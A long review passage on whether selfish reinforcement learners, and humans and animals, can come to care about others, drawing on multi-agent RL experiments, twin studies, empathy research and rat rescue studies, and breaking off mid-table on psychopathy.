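In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games of this type in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A sequential social dilemma has the same payoff structure as the simple games. Players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection or when they are exploited, but they have a reason to defect, either because exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff still or because defecting protects them from being exploited.

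In Gathering, two players collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no reward directly. After 40 million steps of training, the learners fired often where apples were scarce and much less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more often as the bonus for joint captures grew.

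Larger networks made the learners more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the extra capacity helped the learners acquire the more complex of the profitable behaviours in each game. Learners that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily in both games. Patience makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Gathering it made learners more willing to spend time removing a rival.

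These learners were rewarded only for their own apples and captures. Leibo and colleagues trained separate learners for each level of scarcity. A simple test of whether peaceful behaviour lasts would have been to take learners that had become peaceful when apples were plentiful and keep training them when apples were scarce.

In *SocialJax*, which introduced a faster set of test games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) still described sequential social dilemmas as a significant challenge.

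### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy settings and V₁ is the first agent's expected total reward, an ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

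V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the partner's next learning step to make. It therefore favours behaviour that will teach the partner to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Stable cooperation again requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and theirs was 0.96. Pairs of ordinary learners still defected almost constantly, averaging −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of the time they learned a strategy consistent with tit-for-tat, the copying rule described earlier.

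To predict its partner's next update (Δθ₂), a LOLA agent has to calculate what would increase the partner's reward. The partner's reward therefore appears in the formula for the LOLA agent's own updates, but only to predict the partner. When a LOLA agent trained against an ordinary learner, it averaged a reward of −1.28 and its partner averaged −1.54.

Foerster and colleagues didn't test their agents in one-shot games, but their formula and payoffs imply that a LOLA agent would learn to defect in them. In a single round, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by exactly 1 point whatever the LOLA agent does, so the LOLA agent can't affect what its partner learns. The extra term in the formula is then zero, and the agent learns as any other selfish learner would. If it had stopped learning, it might still cooperate on the first move out of habit.

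A later paper, *COLA* (2022), criticised LOLA agents for "arrogant" behaviour. Each learns as if it could shape a naive partner without adapting to the partner's attempts to shape it.

### Varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) also produced cooperation among selfish agents that took each other's learning into account. They explained this by extortion, in which one player makes cooperation its partner's best option while keeping the larger share for itself. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

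Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special method for anticipating each other's learning if they train with enough different partners. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Half of the games were against another learner, and half were against a simple program with a fixed, randomly chosen rule for responding to the previous round. The agents had to infer from play which kind of partner they had. A standard learner and a planner that used its world model to simulate 15 rounds ahead both came to cooperate with other learners.

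Both types of agent fell back to mutual defection when the researchers either told them who their partners were or removed the fixed-rule partners. Weis and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that meets many unknown partners learns to adapt to each one during the game, which makes it open to extortion. When they trained a new planner against such an agent, the planner learned to extort it. Two extorting planners then became cooperative when trained against each other. The standard learners also moved towards cooperation at this stage, but some pairs later collapsed into defection.

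On this explanation, the agents cooperate because each can put pressure on the other. Nothing in either agent's reward refers to the other's payoff.

Weis and colleagues came close to testing whether cooperation lasts after it stops being rewarded when they examined play partway through training. If an agent recognised a partner with a fixed rule unlike tit-for-tat, it mostly defected. Such a partner would not reward cooperation, so a strategic agent has no reason to offer it. But the agents had met partners like this throughout training and could have learned to exploit them. The result doesn't show how an agent would treat a partner that had returned its cooperation for thousands of rounds and then could no longer do so.

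The games also have a fixed length, so a perfect selfish planner that knew which round was last would reason backwards from it and defect from the start. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to treat the game as endless. A more capable planner with the same reward might therefore cooperate less.

### Reputation among strangers

One-shot games can still reward cooperation, because other people may hear what a player did. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 selfish learners to play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each learner saw only its own reputation and its partner's, which were either good or bad. After each round, a central rule called a social norm updated both reputations.

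| Norm | Defect on a bad partner | Defect on a good partner | Cooperate with a bad partner | Cooperate with a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

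The middle columns show the reputation a player earns. Under the two successful norms, a player can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without losing its own good reputation.

Cooperation took over only after enough learners had begun to withhold help from those with bad reputations. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that helping lowers a learner's reward by 1, being helped raises it by 5, and a fraction q of the population helps only those with good reputations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good reputation in the next round adds 0.9 × 5 × q to the learner's expected reward. Helping therefore increases its total reward only when q is above about 0.22. Below that level, defecting brings more reward, and the few learners who help selectively tend to disappear.

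The learners' rewards don't include their partners' welfare, and whom they help depends on the norm. Under Stern Judging, helping a partner with a bad reputation damages the helper's reputation, so a selfish learner will refuse however much the partner would gain.

Under the All Bad norm, everyone has the same reputation whatever they do, so the players are effectively anonymous. Cooperation collapsed under this norm, as we would expect if the learners cooperate for the sake of their reputations. However, Chiva Gil compared populations that learned under different norms. A stricter test would switch a population that already cooperated under Stern Judging to All Bad and record whether anyone kept helping.

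### Putting other agents into the reward

Some researchers give agents a reward for how others fare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. With N players, the reward of player i becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

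where each sum runs over the other players. The α term penalises having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Mao and colleagues' orchard used only the guilt term. Like Mao and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues replaced the payoffs in these terms with running totals of recent reward, because players don't collect apples at the same moment.

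They tested the terms in the river-cleaning and apple-harvesting games described earlier, with five players. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both. In the river game, groups with the guilt term did much better, and two of the five agents regularly did most of the cleaning. In the harvesting game, a single envious agent protected the apples by fining the others for taking too many. Each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the group lost many points to fines. An envious agent is also better off when the others lose, so envy can make a group cooperate without any concern for the others.

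The added guilt and envy terms also helped for a reason unrelated to concern for others. The damage from overharvesting comes late, so learners struggle to link it to their earlier actions. Guilt and envy penalise selfish behaviour immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared.

#### Giving to someone who cannot repay

Hughes and colleagues also trained agents in a game where the partner can't reciprocate. Two players are in separate rooms, and all the apples are in the left one. The left player can press a button that sends all uneaten apples to the right player. Selfish learners didn't press the button. Agents with the guilt term did, although pressing it could only reduce the number of apples they ate. In another version, the poorer player could destroy the richer one's apples, and envious agents did so without gaining any themselves.

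This is direct evidence that agents with the guilt term will help others at a loss to themselves, even when nobody can return the help. It doesn't support the idea that cooperation can turn into concern, because giving had never earned these agents apples and the designers had put the guilt term into the reward from the start. As in the orchard, the guilt term is an imperfect measure of the other agent's welfare.

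A simpler approach is to add a share w of its partner's payoff to each agent's reward. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w, and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if w is above two thirds. An agent with a modest concern for its partner may therefore still defect when the temptation is large. Hughes and colleagues chose not to reward agents for the group's total because they thought it would assume away the question of how individuals become altruistic. They also noted that such agents receive reward for things they had no part in.

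#### Reward for influencing others

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that earn extra reward for changing what others do. Each agent uses a model of the others to predict how they would have acted if it had done something else. The more its action changes theirs, the more extra reward it receives. Groups of these agents earned more total reward than groups of standard learners, which often failed to learn at all.

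The influence term rewards an agent for changing what other agents do, whether or not the change is good for them. Warning a neighbour about a predator and chasing the neighbour away both count. Higher group earnings in these games are therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would treat someone it could influence more easily by doing harm. The experiments didn't remove the partner's power to reciprocate, which could have separated influence from helpfulness.

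### Helping by enlarging another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted agents that could help others without knowing their goals. They reasoned that almost any goal is easier to reach with more options. Their helper chooses the policy that maximises

C(s₀) + γC(s₁) + γ²C(s₂) + …

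where C(s) measures how much choice another agent, the leader, has in situation s. "Without external rewards" means that the helper receives nothing from the environment for completing the task. It still has a reward, which the designers compute entirely from the leader's situation. Concern for the other agent, or at least for a substitute for its welfare, is the helper's whole objective.

One measure of choice counts the positions the leader could reach within a set number of steps. A simpler one looks only at the leader's next move and calculates the entropy of its policy:

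C = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. A leader that is equally likely to make any of four moves has 2 bits of choice. If it makes one move 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it has about 1.36 bits. If it always makes the same move, it has none, even if that move is exactly what it wants. By this measure, a determined leader looks the same as a trapped one.

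The helpers did well in several tests. In a foraging game, a leader could collect an apple only if the helper stood on the other side of it. The leader eventually earned about as much as it did with a helper that received the same reward as the leader. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers received the same reward as the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because how much choice the leader has changes at every step, while its reward changes only when a pursuer catches it.

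The leader had stopped learning before the helpers began, so it could not learn to reward them. In the game of tag, it could not see them either. The helpers therefore helped with no prospect of help in return, as one would expect from their reward function.

Another test showed that keeping the leader's options open can stop it from getting what it wants. The leader wanted an apple at the end of a narrow corridor and could reach it without help. Helpers that looked far enough ahead kept out of the way. Some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, because it would have had few options inside the corridor.

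### Which experiments removed the reason to cooperate

| Agents | Partner unable to repay | One-shot games | Anonymous partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Foerster and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Weis and colleagues | Mostly defected on partners unlike tit-for-tat | Not tested | Cooperated, but only in long games |
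| Chiva Gil | Only third parties could repay | Cooperated under two norms | Defected when reputations carried no information |
| Hughes and colleagues | Guilty agents gave, selfish ones didn't | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Helped | Not tested | Helped a leader that couldn't see them |

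Wherever agents helped others who could not benefit them in return, either directly or through reputation, the designers had included something about the other agent in the helper's reward. The selfish learners defected when cooperation would have earned them no reward. This only weakly favours Byrnes's view over Barnett's, because none of these experiments let selfish agents cooperate for reward over a long period and then stopped rewarding cooperation while the agents kept learning.

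### An experiment that could separate strategy from motive

The experiment would begin by training planners, whose reward contains only their own payoffs, for a long time with partners that repay help, until the planners helped reliably. The experimenter would then remove the partner's power to repay, in a way the planner could understand without having practised defection in that situation. For example, the planner could learn in a solitary task that a red light means the game is about to end. Later, the experimenter would switch on the light during a long partnership, when the planner had never before seen it with a partner.

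The planner's next choice, before any further learning, would show whether it had been helping for future favours. If it kept helping, it might have failed to connect the red light with the partnership, so the experimenter would need to check its world model's predictions. It might also be acting from habit. To rule this out, the experimenter would repeat such endings while the planner kept learning. The unrewarded habit in the earlier example lasted 128 acts at a learning rate of 0.01, so the test would have to run considerably longer.

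The experimenter could also offer the planner an unfamiliar way to help, such as opening a gate it had never used, since habit alone would not lead the planner to open it. In a separate condition, helping would still earn the planner reward but would no longer benefit the partner.

Two comparison groups would make the results easier to interpret. Agents with a guilt term should keep helping, which would confirm that the test can detect concern. Agents with an internal social reward model, like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's, would show what happens when a learned reward replaces the missing one.

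The final round of a prisoner's dilemma could measure how strongly a learner cares about its partner. Suppose the partner is certain to cooperate, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a cheated partner gets 0. The experimenter gradually raises the payoff for cheating, T, from 3. A planner that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w will cooperate as long as T is below 3 + 3w. If it cheats as soon as T passes 3, its earlier cooperation was strategic. A planner that cooperates until T reaches 3.6, and still does so after long further learning, gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.2, even though its reward function never included that payoff.

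## Evidence from humans and animals: are social motives innate or learned?

Humans often pass the kind of test for caring that nobody has yet given a planner. Many people cooperate in a single anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma, and a few give a kidney to a stranger. Because human brains also learn from reward, humans are the usual counterexample to the argument from MuZero. But they are a counterexample only if they learned to care about others from rewards unrelated to others' welfare.

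### How a brain differs from MuZero

Brains learn their world models by predicting what will happen, whatever the reward. A child who expects a ball to bounce and sees it stay on the ground will expect something different next time, even if nothing good or bad came of it. A brain would therefore go on representing other agents even if its reward were always zero, as would MuZero if it were given EfficientZero's added training target. That removes one part of the argument, but a learner that understands others still needs a reason to prefer that they do well.

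MuZero receives its reward from the game, while a brain has to compute its own. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that a mouse's reward is the signal its brain produces when it eats cheese while hungry, not the cheese itself. If thoughts can also cause reward signals, as in Byrnes's account of sympathy and approval, an act of kindness that brings no food, money or thanks may still bring reward. This doesn't weaken the argument from MuZero, because the social content is then part of the reward.

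Brains also have several training signals, and what triggers them differs between species. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that young birds have reward signals for following their parents, and that beavers may have them for picking up sticks. On this view, people learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their reward signals differ, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. The social content is again in the signals that train the learner. To produce such signals, the innate circuits need their own sensory systems, such as the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex.

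A long childhood is a more serious difficulty for the argument. Caregivers have years to reward a child for kindness, and if children kept what they learned, a selfish reward function could still produce kind adults. Byrnes disputes this in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He accepts that people can get stuck with a childhood accent or phobia, but he argues that adults try out new ways of behaving when they change jobs, move house or fall in love, and keep those that suit their own reward functions.

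He also doubts that parents control the reward even during childhood. Parents praise a child perhaps a few times a day and can't see what the child is thinking. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have 3,000 of them a day. If praise gave a reward of 1 five times a day and each defiant thought gave only 0.01, the thoughts would still bring six times as much reward in total. A commenter replied that nobody lives long enough to explore everything they might find rewarding, so early experience could fix some of a person's values for life. Childhood weakens the argument only to the extent that what children learn survives later experience.

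The last difference is that an animal's reward function changes. Some changes follow an evolved schedule, as when hormones prepare an animal for parenthood, and these affect only the timing of the social content. Learning may also change the reward function. In Byrnes's account, what a person finds rewarding depends partly on experience, through learned predictors. A reward function with no concern for others at birth could then acquire it by adulthood.

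This would still require a circuit that turns the predictor's output into reward, and a way for that circuit to pick out thoughts about people. For the second, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13* suggests that a child's concept of an agent might become linked to reward and fear simply because agents are harder to predict than something like a ball, which follows simple physical rules.

According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come "directly or indirectly" from the innate reward function. Barnett could accept this, since in his account, too, kindness begins as a way to get something else. The disagreement is about how direct the connection is. Animal experiments can help resolve this because the experimenter controls what the animal has had a chance to learn.

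### Drives for parenting, company and touch

Parenting is the clearest case. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. A few weeks after mating, about when their own pups would be born, most males look after pups instead. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard traced this change to a group of cells in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. Mice without these cells were worse parents. When the researchers used light to activate the cells in males that had never mated, the males stopped attacking pups and began to groom them.

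A male that has never gained anything from a pup can't have learned to groom it for reward. But he might groom it as a fixed routine, with no interest in how it fares. In 2018, Johannes Kohl and colleagues, also at Harvard, reported that the same group of cells sends separate branches to different parts of the brain. Activating one branch made mice groom pups, and activating another made them more willing to climb a barrier to reach them. This willingness to overcome an obstacle looks more like a motive than a fixed routine.

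Mice also have a need for company. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, started from the observation that isolated animals interact more than usual when reunited, much as hungry animals eat more. The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* describes the circuit they found. One group of cells in the hypothalamus detects isolation and another responds to reunion. Touch activates the reunion cells, and the mouse's need for company then falls. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, found that the effect of isolation depends on the animal's sex and on the situation.

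This need concerns the lonely mouse's own contact with others. The cells respond to touch, which a miserable companion can presumably provide as well as a contented one. Byrnes thinks loneliness has a separate brain circuit from the one he proposes for compassion. An animal may therefore have an innate interest in others but not in their welfare.

In *The Nature of Love* (1958), Harry Harlow described experiments with infant rhesus monkeys. Many psychologists then believed that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow took newborn monkeys from their mothers and gave each one two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For half the infants, only the wire mother provided milk. Those infants fed from it but still spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother, and frightened infants ran to the cloth mother for comfort.

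If attachment came only from food, the infants that fed from the wire mother should have preferred it. Their preference for the cloth mother is therefore strong evidence against that version of the learning view. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that children learn to value approval. The result is less of a problem for this proposal, which includes touch among the rewards. The result also isn't evidence about concern for others, because a cloth mother has no welfare to care about.

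Later work by Harlow and his colleagues showed that monkeys' social behaviour depends heavily on experience. Monkeys raised without real mothers or playmates behaved abnormally towards other monkeys, and many of the females neglected or attacked their first infants. Any drives they were born with were not enough to make them good mothers.

### What twins and adopted children can show

Nobody can raise human infants in this way, so researchers compare relatives instead. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. The standard method divides the differences between people into three parts: additive genetic effects (A), the environment that children in the same family share (C), and everything else (E), including luck and errors of measurement. If r₁ is the correlation between identical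 twins on some trait and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins, then

A = 2(r₁ − r₂);  C = 2r₂ − r₁;  E = 1 − r₁

With correlations of 0.50 and 0.25, A is 50%, C is 0 and E is 50%. According to Byrnes's review, *Heritability*, these are roughly the usual results for adults in developed countries. Adoption studies also often find that C is close to zero, which means that growing up in the same household hardly makes people more alike in adult personality.

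The formula assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins merely because they are identical. If more similar environments accounted for 0.10 of identical twins' correlation, the corrected figure would be 0.40, and A would fall to 30% while C rose to 10%. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer describes tests of this assumption that use twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. The tests generally support the assumption, though he still recommends some scepticism.

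The gap between twin studies and studies that measure genes directly is larger. For some traits, twin studies put heritability at around 50%, while gene-based studies put it at 5% or less. Byrnes attributes most of the gap in personality to genes that act in combination. Identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few, so these effects make identical twins much more alike. Gene-based studies miss them because they add up the effects of genes one at a time.

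People also disagree about what a C near zero implies for parents. When parents rate how warmly they treat each of two siblings, the ratings for the two correlate at about 0.70, but the correlation is only 0.25 when the children do the rating and 0.20 when outside observers do. Much of what parents do might therefore count as E, because it differs from child to child. Byrnes replies that children provoke different treatment, so a household with one set of rules can punish one child constantly and another never. He adds that some parents are harsher than others with all their children, and this should show up in C if it had lasting effects.

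Even if everyone accepted the figures, they would not show whether concern for others is innate, because heritability measures the causes of differences between people. The number of arms a person has, for example, has low heritability even though genes build arms, because almost everyone is born with two and most exceptions come from accidents. Similarly, a sympathy drive that was equally strong in everyone would have no heritability. Genes can also make people behave differently without affecting their reward functions. A commenter under *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gives the example of someone who inherits a small, weak body and learns to be fearful because more things are dangerous to them.

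The low figure for C has a similar limit. It is evidence against the idea that differences in how families teach kindness produce lasting differences in personality. But a lesson that nearly every family teaches adds nothing to C, however deeply people absorb it, because it doesn't make families differ. So Barnett's account, in which a whole society teaches that theft is wrong, could be true even if C were zero.

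Crime is a partial exception to the usual pattern. One study of offences from childhood to the age of 20 attributed 26% of the differences in antisocial behaviour to the shared environment. Byrnes agrees that families have large effects on children who still live with them, but thinks these effects fade after the children leave home. If he is right, much of what parents teach lasts about as long as they are there to enforce it, as one would expect if the children complied without coming to value what they were taught.

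### Heyes's case that empathy is learned

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018) that babies learn the most basic form of empathy, in which one person's emotion automatically sets off the same emotion in another. A distressed baby hears itself cry, so it comes to link the sound of crying with distress. Parents imitate their babies' expressions, so a smiling baby comes to link the sight of a smile with the feeling that accompanies its own. When a loud noise frightens both parent and child, the child sees a frightened face while it is afraid. After enough of these experiences, hearing or seeing someone else's emotion produces the same feeling in the child.

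Heyes had already made the same argument about mirror neurons, where she and her colleagues could test it. In an experiment that Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes published in 2007, people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. This practice reversed a response that many researchers took to be innate: seeing an index finger move now affected the muscle of people's own little finger more than seeing a little finger move did.

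These associations need no social drive, since all the rewards and punishments involved are the baby's own. But they face the problem Byrnes raised for Millidge's spillover. Suppose the update rule governs the link between crying and distress, and the child is itself distressed during a fraction f of the cries it hears. The strength of the link then settles near f. The link would be strong in a baby that mostly hears its own cries, but would weaken as the child grew older, cried less and heard many other children cry, unless something else maintained it.

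A child who can tell its own cry from other cries would lose the link faster, because it could learn that other babies' cries mean nothing for itself. Newborns seem able to tell the difference. Grace Martin and Russell Clark reported in 1982 that newborns tended to cry when they heard a recording of another newborn crying, but not when they heard a recording of their own cry. This is hard to reconcile with Heyes's account, which suggests that a baby's own cry should have the stronger effect. However, newborns may cry at another baby's cry only because the noise is unpleasant.

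Gęsiarz and Crockett also cite evidence that two-day-old babies look longer at happy faces than at fearful or neutral ones, and longer at faces that look straight at them. Babies this young have had little time to learn these preferences from rewards. An innate preference for smiling faces would give a child some reason to make people smile, but looking longer at a happy face doesn't show that a baby wants the person to be happy.

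Even if Heyes is right about emotional contagion, a baby that becomes distressed when others are distressed still has to acquire a motive to help them instead of looking away.

In an online debate with Byrnes, another participant proposed a different learning account, in which social motives grow out of a general drive to keep one's options open. On this account, a baby tries to gain control over whatever affects it, beginning with its own limbs, and soon discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods affect it a great deal. The participant described a dog and a cat that had invented a chasing game, and thought that the cat ran because being pinned down left it with few options. Byrnes objected that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age, so each species must have more specific drives. The participant also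 admitted that it would take a further explanation to show why neither animal bit or scratched with full force, which is the part of the game that matters for the question of caring.

### Pairing another person's happiness with one's own reward

The most direct experiments on learned concern come from Yi Zhang and fellow psychologists at the University of Southern California. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. Earlier theories held that people come to associate particular signs, such as another person's smile, with their own rewards. Zhang's team asked whether people could come to value the other person's happiness itself, which would let their concern carry over to situations without those signs.

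In the experiment Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character go through good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether the participant had gained or lost. For some participants, gains followed the good moments and losses followed the bad ones, while for others the pairing was reversed.

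The participants then saw new scenes with the same character but no longer received a reward. Those who had gained from the character's happiness reported more empathy and worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle".

In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Choosing a card it liked sometimes reduced their own points. Participants who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose the preferred card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing a different one.

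This is close to the first half of the persistence test, and it is stronger evidence than a persisting habit would be, because participants had never chosen gifts during the training. It also helps with a gap in Rigoli's account of acquired rewards, because participants appear to have attached value to another person's state of mind, which is more abstract than the light a rat can learn to value.

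A test soon after training would find an effect even if the acquired value was decaying to zero, because at a learning rate of 0.1 the value keeps about 35% of its strength after ten unrewarded scenes. A stricter test of whether the value lasts would show participants several hundred more scenes in which the character's happiness brought them nothing, then offer the gifts again.

The comparison also does not show whether the group that gains when the character is happy came to care more or the group that loses came to care less. A third group whose gains and losses were unrelated to the character's happiness would help to separate these possibilities.

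The main difficulty is that adults come to the experiment with whatever social drives they already have. If a character's good fortune is also the participant's own, Byrnes's sympathy circuit could easily register that character as a friend. Participants would then empathise with the character in new scenes and give up points for it, as they did. Heyes, Barnett and Byrnes would all predict this result. Only a learner known to have no social drives could show that association is enough by itself, and no human adult is known to lack them.

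Other human studies have the same limitation. In *Autistic Traits Moderate the Impact of Reward Learning on Social Behaviour*, participants learned to associate a face with reward and later played a ball-tossing game. The stronger the association, the more often they threw the ball to that person. Linkamp (2024) describes an experiment by Grit Hein's group at the University of Würzburg, in which people rated their empathy for someone in pain, saw how others had reacted, and then rated their empathy for a new person. Their ratings rose after they saw empathic reactions and fell after they saw unempathic ones. So learning adjusts how much people empathise and with whom, but an innate drive for approval could explain why they adopt the reactions they see in others.

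Reported empathy is also an imperfect guide to what people will do. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three experiments in which 1,188 participants had to learn by trial and error which choices would help real people in need. Raising or lowering their empathy made no difference to how well they learned. People with more empathic concern learned slightly better, but this correlation does not show that their concern was the cause.

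Young children are better subjects for this question because they have had less time to learn. Dolan (2026), in *Toddlers are happier giving treats to others than receiving them, study finds*, reports that toddlers showed more happiness when they shared treats than when they received them. But toddlers have already had many chances to see adults smile at them for sharing, so this happiness may still be learned.

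In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello measured the pupils of two-year-olds who watched an adult struggle to reach something. The children's pupils, which widen with arousal, shrank by about as much when someone else helped the adult as when the child did. A cover story by the Association for Psychological Science concludes that the relief of suffering is itself rewarding, whoever brings it about. A child who wanted only praise for helping should have cared who helped. The finding doesn't show where the motive to help came from, but it suggests that by the age of two the motive concerns the other person's problem and not just the child's part in solving it.

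### Rats that free companions and avoid harming them

Experimenters know much more about a laboratory rat's history. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason shut a rat in a narrow tube and let its cagemate roam the arena around it. The tube's door could be opened only from outside, and nobody taught the free rat how to open it. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to do so. Only 5 of 40 learned when the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

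When one tube held chocolate chips and another held the cagemate, most rats opened both and often left some chips for the other rat. This suggests that freeing a companion was worth about as much to them as chocolate. It is weaker evidence of sacrifice, since freeing the companion meant losing at most a few chips. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, cites the experiment as evidence of prosocial instincts in mammals because the rats freed their companions even when they could have had chocolate instead, but the rats did not have to choose between the two.

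Rats may free a trapped rat simply because they want company, as the work on isolated mice would suggest. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had already tested for this with a version in which the trapped rat escaped into a separate area, and the free rats kept opening the door. But those rats had first learned to open it in the shared arena, so they may have continued out of habit. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues tested rats under various arrangements and concluded that a desire for contact was enough to explain the behaviour. In 2020, however, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported that rats pulled a chain to let a cagemate out of a pool of water whether or not the two could then meet.

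The rescuer may also want to end its own discomfort. In a 2016 experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal's group, rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube for chocolate but no longer freed trapped companions. Rats apparently have to be upset before they will help. A rat might open the door because it is upset that its companion is in trouble, which is something like sympathy, or just because it wants an alarming noise to stop, which is not.

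Which companions a rat will help depends on its upbringing. In a 2014 study, white rats freed trapped white strangers but not trapped strangers from an unfamiliar black-and-white strain. White rats raised from birth with the black-and-white strain freed strangers of that strain but left other white rats trapped. Genes therefore don't specify whom a rat should help. This fits both Byrnes's view that an innate drive attaches to learned categories and the view that rats learn to value the kind of animal they grew up with. It counts against any theory in which a rat helps others in proportion to how much they resemble it. Millidge's mechanism predicts such helping unless a rat's idea of itself comes from its companions.

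Other experiments gave animals food for actions that hurt another animal. In 1959, Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food, then arranged for each press to shock a neighbouring rat. The rats pressed less, and the reduction was largest in those that had earlier been shocked at the same moments as another rat and smallest in those that had never been shocked. In 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues reported that some rhesus monkeys avoided shocking another monkey even though this left them hungry. One went twelve days without pulling the chain that delivered food.

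Heyes's account would predict Church's pattern, since the rats given paired shocks had learned to connect another's squeals with their own pain. The pattern also suggests a selfish explanation, which is that such a rat treats a squeal as a sign that it may be shocked too, and so has a reason to stop whatever causes the squeal. This reason should disappear once the rat learns that squeals no longer come before shocks.

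Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues repeated the idea in 2020 with two levers that gave equal amounts of food. When they added a shock to the neighbour for pressing a rat's preferred lever, the rats used that lever less, whether or not they knew the neighbour. Rats that had felt shocks themselves again reacted more strongly. The researchers then raised the payoff for causing harm:

| Pellets from the harmful lever | Pellets from the harmless lever | What the rats did |
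|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Used the harmful lever less |
| 2 | 1 | Used the harmful lever less |
| 3 | 1 | Did not use it less |

So a typical rat would give up one pellet to spare its neighbour a shock, but not two. This trade-off is a version of the measurement proposed earlier for planners, and it implies that the rat gives a small positive weight to sparing its neighbour pain. The effect also shrank when the researchers switched off part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region rats need to catch fear from one another.

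Every rat in these studies had lived with other rats, and most had huddled with littermates from birth. The experiments therefore cannot rule out learning the way the work on males and pups does. But they make it unlikely that concern for others depends on moral teaching or on protecting a reputation.

### Psychopathy as a test

People with psychopathy are callous, feel little guilt and readily manipulate others, and many are also impulsive. Most have normal intelligence and grew up among people who cared about one another. Psychopathy would be hard to explain if normal intelligence and an ordinary upbringing were enough to produce concern for others. Innate and learned accounts of social motives attribute it to different causes.

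| View | What should differ in psychopathy |
|---|---|
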